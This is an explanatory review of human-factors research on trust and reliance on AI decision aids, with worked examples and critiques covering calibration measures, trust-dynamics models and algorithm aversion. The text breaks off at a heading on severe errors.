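# Trust and reliance on AI decision aids: what happens when users notice errors and when they do not

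## Trust, reliance and the four outcomes of machine advice

A decision aid gives a person a recommendation, classification or alert and leaves the decision to that person. Examples include software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist, a score on a loan officer's screen, a collision warning on a ship's bridge, and a route that a phone proposes to a driver. Such aids are often right, in some tasks more often than the people they advise, but none is always right. Users therefore have to decide case by case how much weight to give the advice, usually before anyone knows the correct answer. Engineers and psychologists have studied that decision since at least the early 1980s, first in process plants and cockpits, where the machine often acted on its own while a person monitored it, and more recently with AI systems that only advise.

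### Trust and reliance

Researchers in this field distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the user's expectation that the aid will help in an uncertain situation where the user has something to lose. This definition comes from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review that later work on AI advice still builds on. Reliance is behaviour, namely whether the user uses the aid's advice in the decision. Researchers can observe reliance directly, but they have to ask users about trust.

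People can rely completely on a system they trust little. For example, a driver whose navigation app sent her down a closed road last month might be stuck in traffic and late for a train when the app proposes a turn through streets she does not know. She thinks the app may well be wrong again, but she follows it because she has no time to work out her own route. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the similar case of a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best available choice. People can also trust a system without relying on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and mean to use it, but do not have enough time to switch it on.

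Lee and See explain this with a sequence from social psychology. Experience gives the user beliefs about the aid, and these beliefs shape the user's trust, which is an attitude. Trust helps to form an intention to rely on the aid or not, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload and the user's confidence in their own ability also affect the intention. In one study they cite, errors by a car navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

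A widely cited alternative, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) adopts, defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. Lee and See object that researchers who count the intention or the act itself as trust can no longer separate the influence of trust from that of workload or self-confidence.

Trust and reliance are moderately correlated. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of .425 between participants' answers on a scale of trust and intention to believe the system and their tendency to follow its recommendations. The answers account for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. A trust questionnaire therefore gives some indication of how users will behave, but it is a poor substitute for recording their behaviour directly.

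### Reliability and calibration

Reliability is the share of cases in which the aid is right, so it depends on which cases are included. Schemmer and colleagues built a classifier that correctly labelled 86 per cent of the hotel reviews in their data. They then chose the reviews for their experiment so that the aid's reliability for participants was only 50 per cent.

Calibration is the match between a user's trust and the aid's actual reliability. Someone who expects nine good recommendations in ten from an aid that gives nine is well calibrated. Someone who expects ten overtrusts the aid, and someone who expects six distrusts it, which in Lee and See's terms means trusting it less than its capability warrants. They add two finer requirements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is the degree to which a user's trust changes with the aid's capability. A user who trusts an aid that is right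 60 per cent of the time about as much as one that is right 95 per cent of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A doctor with high specificity might trust an image reader on sharp scans and doubt it on blurred ones.

### The four outcomes

For a single recommendation the possibilities are few. The advice is right or wrong, and the user accepts or rejects it.

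| | User accepts the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Anything that simply makes users more willing to accept advice should reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance, so a rise in acceptance alone does not show improvement. Over-reliance is not rare. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that participants correctly overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases when it came without an explanation and in 37.7 per cent when it came with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

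Whether a user can avoid both errors depends on how recognisable the aid's mistakes are. Schemmer and colleagues argue that if the mistakes follow no pattern a person could recognise, judging case by case is pointless. The user then does best by always following an aid that is better on average than the user, and never following one that is worse.

### Two measures of appropriate reliance

The table leaves out what the user would have decided alone. If a radiologist already thinks a scan is clear and the aid agrees, her final answer does not show whether she relied on it. If both are wrong, the aid did not lead her to abandon a correct answer, but it may have made her less likely to look again. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier evidence that people scrutinise an AI system's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion.

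Schemmer and colleagues therefore have the user answer twice, once before seeing the advice and once after. They set aside the cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, and calculate two ratios from the rest. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often a user who began wrong adopts correct advice:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases where the user began wrong, the advice was right, and the user ended right}}{\text{all cases where the user began wrong and the advice was right}}$$

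Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often a user who began right resists wrong advice:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases where the user began right, the advice was wrong, and the user ended right}}{\text{all cases where the user began right and the advice was wrong}}$$

Both range from 0 to 1. Suppose a claims clerk sorts 100 insurance claims into genuine and fraudulent. She is right on 60 by herself, and the aid is right on 80. When the aid agrees with her, she keeps her answer.

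| Her first answer | Advice | Cases | What she does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | Keeps her answer | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Switches in 18, stays in 12 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Stays in 7, switches in 3 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |

Her RAIR is 18/30, or 0.60, and her RSR is 7/10, or 0.70. She makes 75 correct decisions, more than the 60 she would make alone but fewer than the aid's 80. In general, her score is 50 + (30 × RAIR) + (10 × RSR), so she would score 90 with perfect values on both measures. Her main problem is that she rejects too much correct advice. If her RAIR stayed at 0.60, she would reach only 78 even if she resisted every wrong recommendation that contradicted her. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate, in terms of performance, only when the person with the aid does better than either would alone.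 The clerk doesn't meet that standard, since she would have scored 80 by accepting every recommendation.

The same 100 cases yield two different figures for over-reliance. The broad measure counts all 20 cases where the advice was wrong, and the clerk ended up with the aid's wrong answer in 13 of them. Schemmer and colleagues would count only the 10 of those cases in which her first answer was right, and she switched to the aid's wrong answer in three. The difference matters when comparing published results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which ten used the broad measure and ten used the narrower one.

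Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 200 people recruited online, who each judged 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake. One group saw only the aid's verdict, while the other also saw the words that most influenced it highlighted. RAIR was 29.59 per cent without highlighting and 38.87 per cent with it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). RSR barely differed, at 71.87 per cent without highlighting and 69.45 per cent with it. Average trust ratings were almost identical in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so reliance seems to have changed without a visible change in trust.

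The researchers read the high RSR in the first group as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but this seems too generous. An RSR of 71.87 per cent means that participants who started with the right answer switched to follow wrong advice about 28 per cent of the time. Those who started with the wrong answer switched to follow right advice about 30 per cent of the time. Such similar rates look more like a general reluctance to change an answer than an ability to tell good advice from bad. With highlighting, the rates were roughly 31 per cent for wrong advice and 39 per cent for right advice, a modest improvement. Either ratio on its own can be high just because a user rarely changes an answer or usually accepts advice, whether or not the advice is right.

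The ratios can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations containing examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations based on features, but a lower RSR than no explanation. The confidence intervals are wide (0.3 to 32.9 per cent for the increase in RAIR, 1.0 to 24.6 per cent for the decrease in RSR), so both effect sizes are uncertain. One would expect this pattern if examples make advice more persuasive regardless of its quality.

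### Where the framework came from

These measures are recent, but the problem behind them is older than modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described process plants in which designers had automated whatever they could and left the operator to monitor the system and take over when it failed. It cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happened. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

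A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check it. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task" because the operator can at best judge whether the computer's decisions look acceptable. An automatic controller can also compensate for a developing fault so well that no trend appears until the process is beyond control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

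Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied much of the vocabulary. They defined use as the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can take the form of poor monitoring or biased decisions. Researchers now discuss these as complacency (checking a system less because it has worked well so far) and automation bias (favouring the machine's recommendation over contrary evidence). Disuse is neglect or underuse, which Parasuraman and Riley commonly traced to false alarms. Designers make false alarms more likely when they ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. If one case in a thousand is dangerous, and an alarm catches it but also sounds for one harmless case in a hundred, about ten alarms in every eleven are false. Abuse is the fault of designers and managers who automate a function without considering how that affects the people who remain.

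Lee and See then argued that overtrust tends to produce misuse and distrust tends to produce disuse. Designers should therefore aim for trust that matches what the system can do, which may mean lowering users' trust. Lee and See also argued that trust and reliance affect each other. People check a system less often when they trust it highly, so their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults. People who distrust a system tend not to use it, so they have little chance to see it do well.

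Suppose the claims clerk never learns which claims were fraudulent and judges the aid by her own final answers. She will conclude that it was right 81 times in 100, because she accepted 68 correct recommendations and 13 wrong ones. The aid was actually right 80 times, so her trust would be almost perfectly calibrated even though 25 of her decisions were wrong. She would have counted 13 of the aid's errors as successes and 12 of its correct recommendations as errors.

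An error that a user notices is evidence against the aid, and it may lead her to reject one that still does better than she does, which researchers call algorithm aversion. An error she misses gives her no reason to trust the aid less, and the wrong answer goes into the file. How do trust, use and later decisions change in each case?

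## How trust changes from one recommendation to the next

Most studies of trust in decision aids measure it once, with a questionnaire at the end. Two users may both report trust of 70 out of 100 after an hour's work, even though one started at 90 and has been losing trust since the first error, while the other started at 50 and has been gaining it. To find out how much a single error lowers trust, researchers have to ask users to rate their trust after every recommendation and track how the ratings change.

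In 1992, Lee and Moray tracked trust from trial to trial in a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants ran two pumps and a heater, by hand or automatically, for 60 trials over three days, and rated their trust after each one. On two trials, a pump responded wrongly. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply at each fault.

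Later work reports three patterns in how trust changes. Trust shows continuity, meaning that a user's current trust depends heavily on their trust a moment before. It also shows a negativity bias, meaning that a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it. Finally, trust stabilises as the user keeps working with the same aid.

Trust also carries over from one kind of task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated AI assistant to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures, in varying order. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel and 90 per cent on pictures. People whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher.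 This carry-over would have misled people who went from grammar to pictures. However, the researchers' rational benchmark, a complete reset between tasks, seems too strict, since a system that is often wrong on one task may well be often wrong on another.

### The Beta model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a model around these three regularities. It represents a user's experience by two running totals, *a* for favourable evidence and *b* for unfavourable evidence. Predicted trust is the favourable share, a number between 0 and 1:

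$$T = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Each success of the aid adds a weight $w_s$ to *a*, and each failure adds a weight $w_f$ to *b*. Both totals start above zero because people have expectations before they use the aid. Trust at each moment follows a Beta distribution, which is a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1. Its shape depends on *a* and *b*, and its mean is *T*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a success has weight 1 and a failure has weight 3. A new user and an experienced user both start with trust of 0.80, but the experienced user's trust is based on five times as much evidence.

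| | New user | Experienced user |
|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 8/10 = 0.80 | 40/50 = 0.80 |
| After one failure | 8/13 = 0.62 | 40/53 = 0.75 |
| After twelve further successes | 20/25 = 0.80 | 52/65 = 0.80 |

The failure costs the new user about 18 points in 100 and the experienced user fewer than five. This is how the model produces stabilisation. One might expect the experienced user to recover sooner as well, but both need twelve successes to get back to 0.80, because a long history also shrinks the effect of each success. In general, the number of successes needed to make up for one failure is

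$$n = \frac{w_f}{w_s} \times \frac{T}{1-T}$$

where *T* is trust before the failure. With the same weights, a user who starts at 0.50 needs three successes and one who starts at 0.90 needs 27. So in the model the time to recover depends on how high trust was and on the ratio of the weights, and the length of experience drops out. Whether people actually recover along this path is a separate question.

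Guo and Yang also derive where trust ends up after very long use. If the aid is right with a constant probability *r*, trust approaches

$$T_\infty = \frac{r\,w_s}{r\,w_s + (1-r)\,w_f}$$

With weights of 1 for successes and 3 for failures, a user's trust eventually settles at 0.75 for an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time and at 0.57 for one that is right 80 per cent of the time. Trust matches reliability in the long run only when the two weights are equal (or the aid is always right or always wrong). Anyone who gives failures more weight will therefore undertrust an imperfect aid, however long they use it. In the earlier example, the user needs twelve successes for every failure to stay at 0.80, but an aid with 90 per cent reliability averages only nine.

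The model counts successes and failures but does not account for their order, so five errors in fifty recommendations lead to the same final trust whether they come at the beginning or the end. Biswas and colleagues cite earlier research in which people gave the most recent outcome extra weight, a pattern the model cannot reproduce. The model also gives old evidence as much weight as new, so it implies that a user with a long good history would be slow to notice that an aid had become worse. Guo and Yang assume constant reliability and list this assumption among the model's limitations.

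### The test with four drones

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from an earlier experiment, in which 39 people supervised four simulated drones. Each participant steered the drones with a joystick and looked for threats in photographs the drones took. Each task had its own display, and participants could see only one at a time. An automatic detector, right in 70, 80 or 90 per cent of cases, signalled whether a photograph contained a threat. Participants completed 100 trials in about an hour and rated their trust after each.

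The researchers treated each participant in turn as a new user. They estimated typical starting totals and weights from the other 38 people, then adjusted them using the new user's ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth rating after that. The model then predicted the remaining ratings from the detector's record of successes and failures.

Guo and Yang's model had a typical error (the root mean square error, averaged over participants) of 0.072, or about seven points on a 100-point scale. A time-series model that Lee and Moray had developed from their pasteurisation experiment had an error of 0.101, and a more recent model called Optimo had an error of 0.139. Guo and Yang had modified the other two models to use only the machine's performance, so all three used the same data, but Optimo lacked information about the user's behaviour that it was designed to use.

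A comparison with a simpler model, one that assumes trust stays at the user's last reported level, would have been more informative. Without it, it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy comes from the updating rule and how much from trust often changing little. The error also depended on how often users reported their trust, falling to 0.059 when the model received a new rating every two trials and rising to 0.085 when it received one every 25.

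The test also suited the model because each result was simply right or wrong and the user saw it immediately, as the model assumes. The model would need an extension to cover errors that nobody notices.

### Do failures really weigh more?

In the drone data, the fitted weight for failures was generally larger than the weight for successes. But many reports of negativity bias rest on the simpler observation that trust falls further after a failure than it rises after a success. This alone does not show that people give failures more weight.

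A user with totals of 8 for success and 2 for failure, who gives both kinds of experience a weight of 1, has a trust of 0.80. A success raises it to 0.82, while a failure lowers it to 0.73. The fall is four times the rise even though the user is unbiased, because someone who already expects success learns little from one more. With equal weights, the ratio of fall to rise is always $T/(1-T)$, so any user whose trust is above one half will appear to overreact to failures.

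The experiment by Yang and colleagues allows a rough check. They showed 75 people 150 pictures for two seconds each, then had them write about four famous people for four minutes to make the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, an aid recommended the left or the right picture, and they gave a final answer. The screen then showed whether this answer was correct, which also revealed whether the aid had been right, and participants rated their trust from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group.

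| User's first answer | Aid's advice | User's final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |

The two missing combinations hardly ever occurred, because almost nobody abandoned an answer that the aid supported.

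When the user was wrong both before and after the advice, a failure of the aid moved trust 2.6 times as far as a success. When the user was right both times, the ratio was 3.1. Average trust at the end was 57, 74 and 82 in the three groups, or about 71 overall if the groups were of similar size. At that level trust has more room to fall than to rise, so the ratio would be about 2.4 even if people weighed failures and successes equally. This rough calculation suggests that people weighed failures more heavily, but only by roughly 10 to 30 per cent. Most of the observed asymmetry would come from people trusting the aid fairly well to begin with.

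#### Outcome bias and the contrast effect

The experiment mainly tested whether the same performance by the aid could change trust by different amounts. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision more harshly because it turned out badly. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a medical system wrongly tells two patients that they do not need a colonoscopy. One insists on having it anyway, and doctors remove the dangerous growths in time. The other cannot afford it and develops cancer. The system made the same mistake in both cases, but people may well forgive it more easily in the first.

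The memory experiment found this pattern after the aid failed. Users who had begun with the right answer lost 5.0 points of trust if they ended up wrong and 3.7 if they ended up right (p = 0.01). After the aid succeeded, trust rose by 1.9 points when the final answer was right and 1.6 when it was wrong, with no clear difference between the two. Yang and colleagues suggest that people protect their self-esteem by giving the aid too little credit when it helps them correct a mistake.

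It is less clear that the difference after failures is irrational. The patients' outcomes differed partly because of money, but in the memory task the outcome depended entirely on whether the user followed the advice. Users who ended up wrong had given up a correct answer because of the aid, so it seems reasonable for them to trust it less. They may also have trusted the aid more at that moment, and in the Beta model a failure lowers trust more when trust is higher. Comparing different trials by the same people does not remove this problem.

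The contrast effect is a shift in judgment caused by comparison, here between the aid's performance and the user's own. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when the user's first answer had been wrong and by 1.2 when it had been right (p < 0.001). Wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when the user's first answer had been right and by 4.2 when it had been wrong, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). People thus seem to give an aid more credit for a correct answer they did not know themselves. If so, a skilled user would build trust more slowly than a novice, even if both saw the same recommendations.

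These differences are all about a point or less on a 100-point scale, but they could add up over many recommendations. The Beta model can't represent them because it gives every failure the same weight, whatever the user did.

### Bayesian decision-makers, oscillators and disbelievers

The model did not fit all 39 drone supervisors equally well. Four of them reported very low trust almost throughout, and some others' trust swung up and down in ways that the detector's performance did not explain. Guo and Yang used cluster analysis, which groups similar cases, to sort participants by their average trust and by how closely the model matched their ratings. They called the groups Bayesian decision-makers, whose trust follows the model; oscillators, whose trust fluctuates widely; and disbelievers, whose trust stays low.

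Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, looked for the same groups among 130 people who used a less accurate aid. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while a detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" for each new set of four photographs. They could accept the announcement or switch displays and check the photographs themselves, which took time away from the joystick. The detector was right in only 62 to 70 per cent of the 100 trials.

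| | Bayesian decision-makers | Disbelievers | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 91 | 25 | 14 |
| Followed the detector without checking | 42% | 18% | 40% |
| Checked the photographs | 51% | 78% | 54% |
| Joystick score (out of 1,000) | 695 | 562 | 712 |
| Detection score (out of 500) | 387 | 402 | 375 |
| Average weight of a success | 2.21 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Average weight of a failure | 1.88 | 6.48 | 0.07 |

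The disbelievers' extra checking lowered their scores on the joystick task and did not clearly improve their detection scores, since the differences in detection between the groups could be due to chance. But the detection score also penalised slow reports of a threat, so the disbelievers may have been more accurate than their scores suggest.

The fitted weights are a further reason to doubt that failures generally count for more than successes. The Bayesian decision-makers, 70 per cent of the sample, gave slightly more weight to successes on average. The averages across all 130 people, 1.64 for a success and 2.57 for a failure, look like negativity bias, but the 25 disbelievers account for nearly half of the overall failure weight. In the earlier drone study, by contrast, failures weighed more for most people. Perhaps errors are less surprising when an aid makes so many of them, though neither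 study tested this. The model also does not distinguish missed threats from false alarms, which people may not regard as equally serious.

"Bayesian decision-maker" is a generous name for the largest group, because it could include people whose trust hardly changed. The only criteria were that a person's trust was fairly high and that the model could predict it closely. The group's average starting totals were about 232 and 128. A user with these totals and the group's average weights would start with trust of 0.64 and lose only about 0.003 after the first failure. Averages can hide a lot of variation, but the group may well include many people who barely updated their trust.

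Chung and Yang also tried to predict a person's group from personality and expectations. Disbelievers tended to score higher on neuroticism and to expect less of automated systems. Oscillators scored higher on extraversion and positive mood, among other traits, but this is weak evidence because there were only 14 of them. A decision tree built on seven such characteristics put 70 per cent of people in the right group, which is no better than calling everyone a Bayesian decision-maker, since 91 of the 130 people were. The tree did identify 88 per cent of the disbelievers and all of the oscillators. But 88 per cent is 22 of the 25 disbelievers in the whole sample, so the count probably includes people whose data the researchers used to build the tree.

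### Experiences that leave trust unchanged

The Beta model assumes that every experience moves trust, if only slightly. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) examined this assumption in *The Belief Update Gate* by reanalysing their experiment with grammar, travel and picture tasks. Each of the 240 participants completed ten trials per task, for a total of 7,200. In each trial, they decided whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the AI's answer and the correct one. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right next time. This rating is narrower than trust in general, but close to what *T* represents in the model.

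The original analysis had compared these estimates with a Bayesian benchmark, equivalent to the Beta model with both weights set to 1. To find the starting totals, the researchers asked people beforehand what they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong answer. For example, if someone's estimate is 60 now and they say it would be about 64 after a correct answer and about 55 after a wrong one, their starting totals are 6 and 4. Biswas and colleagues found that people revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as the benchmark implied.

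The reanalysis showed that this average describes few individual trials. The estimate did not change in 67.3 per cent of trials, and it changed by less than five points in 76.4 per cent. A slope of 1 between actual and benchmark changes would mean full agreement with the benchmark. The slope was 0.494 across all comparable trials, but 0.949 when Biswas and colleagues kept only those in which the estimate changed. Leaving out every trial without a change inevitably makes the response look stronger, so they rightly do not conclude that people update almost perfectly when they update at all.

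People were more likely to change their estimate when the result was further from what they had expected. For a surprise of the same size, they were somewhat less likely to change it after a correct answer than after a wrong one. About 37 per cent of estimates changed in the first three trials of a task and around 30 per cent in later trials, so most estimates stayed the same even early on.

The people who never changed an estimate saw results about as surprising as everyone else did. The average gap between estimate and outcome was 0.443 for them and 0.446 for the others. By the end of a task they were also less well calibrated, with estimates off by 29.5 points on average, compared with 21.1 for participants who had changed an estimate at least once.

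People's beliefs may change even when their reported estimates do not. The experienced user in the earlier example would move from 80 to 80.4 after a success, and could reasonably leave the slider where it was. People may also have tired of answering the same question thirty times. Biswas and colleagues compared several models with the sequences of estimates. The plain Bayesian benchmark predicted no change in only 4.9 per cent of trials, against 66.7 per cent observed in the sequences they could model. A version that allowed people to underweight the evidence and report rounded figures predicted no change in 67.2 per cent, so rounding could account for many of the unchanged estimates.

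A model with no updating fitted best in 233 of 656 individual sequences, a model with different learning rates for good and bad news in 171, and the plain Bayesian benchmark in six. These figures are only a rough guide to what people were doing, because ten trials are too few to separate the models reliably. When the researchers ran the same analysis on sequences simulated from the no-updating model, it picked the correct model only 60 per cent of the time, and it did worse on sequences simulated from the other models they tested.

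The Beta model may still describe how average trust changes over time, because many unchanged ratings and a few large changes can average out to a smooth curve. It is less reliable for estimating one person's trust at a given moment. A designer who used it to adjust an aid's warnings to the user's current trust would be assuming that trust changes slightly after every recommendation, although the user would report no change about two-thirds of the time.

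## What a noticed error does to trust and use

In the memory experiment by Yang and colleagues, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by about four or five points out of 100. Even a loss this small can change what a user does. Someone who notices an error may check the next recommendations more carefully or reject advice she would otherwise have accepted. If she only slightly preferred the aid to her own judgment, she may stop using it and lose its help even where it is right.

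### More checking

Extra checking is often useful. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a fault occurred, an aid proposed a diagnosis, which participants could accept at once or first compare with tank levels, flow rates and graphs. The researchers warned all participants that the aid was not perfect and told them to always check its diagnoses. For half of the participants, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. All participants then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

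| Correct diagnoses before the final error | Accepted the final wrong diagnosis: no earlier error | Accepted the final wrong diagnosis: earlier error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 9 of the 44 participants who had not seen an earlier error followed the wrong advice, compared with 2 of the 44 who had (p < 0.03). Nearly all of this difference comes from people who saw only five correct diagnoses in between. After 20 correct diagnoses, the groups differed by one person. The groups are too small to show that the effect of seeing an error fades, but the combined figures are not good evidence that it lasts.

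Among people who worked with the aid for the full two hours, those who had seen an early error looked at 97.4 per cent of the relevant information before accepting a correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0 per cent for those who had not. This gap in checking did not close during the session.

Drivers returned to their old habits faster than the students did. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 drivers watched videos in a simulated self-driving car. When the car swerved into the next lane early in the drive, drivers looked at the road more. Once the swerving stopped, they went back to the videos about as quickly as they had turned away from them. The difference may be because the students' main task was dealing with faults, alongside two smaller ones, whereas the drivers had to look away from a video to watch the road.

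### Abandoning a better forecaster

Many organisations never adopt algorithms that could help them. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst (2020) cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. The firms that did use them made fewer forecasting errors, though well-run firms may be more likely to adopt algorithms.

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether seeing an algorithm make mistakes contributes to people's reluctance to use algorithms. They ran five experiments with 2,367 participants in total. In one, 361 people acted as university admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done compared with their classmates, using information such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

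Some participants first made 15 practice predictions and saw the correct answers. Others saw the model's practice predictions and the answers, did both, or skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for all of the next ten students. They earned a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

The model was far from perfect, but its predictions correlated more strongly with the students' results (.53) than the participants' predictions did (.16). In two other experiments, people ranked American states by their number of departing air passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In all four experiments that varied what participants saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Seeing the human forecaster's mistakes did not make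 people significantly less likely to choose the human.

Of the 741 people who saw both sets of predictions, 610 saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments, even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had seen none of its results. In the smaller of the two air-passenger experiments, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The effect was not always large. In the larger air-passenger experiment, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be perfect, 63 per cent of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55 per cent of those who had.

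In the admissions experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants how often they thought each forecaster came within five percentiles of the truth, and the average payments show how often each one did. The participants' estimates do not support the conclusion that they had become too pessimistic about the model.

| What participants had seen | Estimate for the model | Estimate for themselves |
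|---|---|---|
| No results | 46.5% | 37.0% |
| Their own results | 47.6% | 27.2% |
| The model's results | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Both | 36.7% | 31.6% |
| Actual accuracy | about 18% | about 14% |

People who had seen the model's results overestimated it less than people who had not. Their trust in the model became better calibrated while their choices became worse. Those who saw both forecasters even got the difference about right on average, putting the model five points ahead when it was really four points ahead. Yet across the five experiments, people who had seen the model perform chose the human forecaster most of the time. (Participants gave these estimates after making their choice, so some may have adjusted them to justify it.)

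Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people chose the model only if they were more confident in it than in the human. If they were equally confident in both, the majority chose the human. People can therefore stop using an algorithm even if their confidence in it falls only to the level of their confidence in the human. Self-confidence also matters. In another experiment, some participants were paid for any prediction within 20 percentiles of the truth, while others were paid under much stricter rules. The first group were more confident in their own predictions than the others were, but no more confident in the model's, and fewer of them chose the model.

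No group in these experiments saw the model perform without errors, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of seeing mistakes from that of seeing results in general. Participants with no experience of the air-passenger task also expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when it could get only about six right, so almost any real model would have disappointed them.

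*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes this expectation of flawless performance as a "perfect automation" schema, and suggests that it leads people to give errors too much weight when they estimate reliability. But high expectations do not always lead to low estimates. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers told people that an aid was 60, 75 or 90 per cent reliable, although it was right 75 per cent of the time for everyone. People told 60 or 75 per cent underestimated its reliability, while those told 90 per cent gave more accurate estimates.

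### Algorithm appreciation and the treatment of human errors

People who have not seen an algorithm make mistakes often prefer its advice to a person's. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) called this algorithm appreciation. In their experiments, people made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their answer. They moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than from a person. The preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did.

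These findings conflict less with algorithm aversion than the two names suggest. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had seen no results were also more confident in the model than in the human, by 3.04 to 2.70 on a five-point scale in the admissions experiment and by 3.75 to 2.92 in the larger air-passenger experiment. Among participants who had seen the model's results, the model had no such lead in the admissions experiment and a lead of only about half a point in the air-passenger one. The experiments also tested different questions, and a person may value an algorithm's advice above a stranger's but still value her own opinion most.

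The claim that people forgive humans more readily than machines is less well supported. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played students choosing courses with the help of a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser missed that the student had picked an invalid course. Then either the adviser found the mistake in a rule book, the adviser called on an AI assistant that found it, or an AI assistant flagged it automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

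Participants trusted the adviser less after an error, even though the error did no lasting harm. When no AI was involved, average trust in the adviser was 85 out of 100 without an error and 64 with one. When the adviser called on the AI, the figures were 83 and 67. Participants were also less willing to use the same adviser again after an error. This drop looked smallest when the AI intervened automatically, but the differences between the versions could easily be due to chance.

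In the forecasting experiments, the human forecaster was either the participant or another participant, so people had little reason to expect expertise. People may judge errors harshly from any source they expect to be reliable, whether a professional or a machine. To test this, researchers would have to show people the same error made by an expert and by an algorithm, and neither set of experiments did so.

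Kim and colleagues also found that participants trusted the AI no more when it caught the adviser's error than in versions with no error to catch. The AI never made a mistake, so participants may already have assumed that it would work. They also learned nothing about how it had found the error or how certain it was.

### Errors that do more damage

#### Easy errors

When an aid makes an error on a task that users find easy, they readily notice it and find it hard to excuse. Zhang and colleagues cite research by Madhavan and others in which people searched for targets with an imperfect aid. In one experiment, the aid missed targets either only on easy trials or only on difficult ones. In another, it erred either only on difficult trials or on both easy and difficult ones, and its errors were either misses or false alarms. People who saw the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less, disagreed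 with it more on difficult trials, and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

This inference usually makes sense for a human colleague, who will probably miss a camouflaged tank in a photograph if he cannot find an obvious one. But a machine may find different things difficult. A detector might miss a large target because of an odd shadow and still do well on small targets that people overlook. So users who make this inference may reject the aid's advice on the cases where they need help most.

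#### Severe errors

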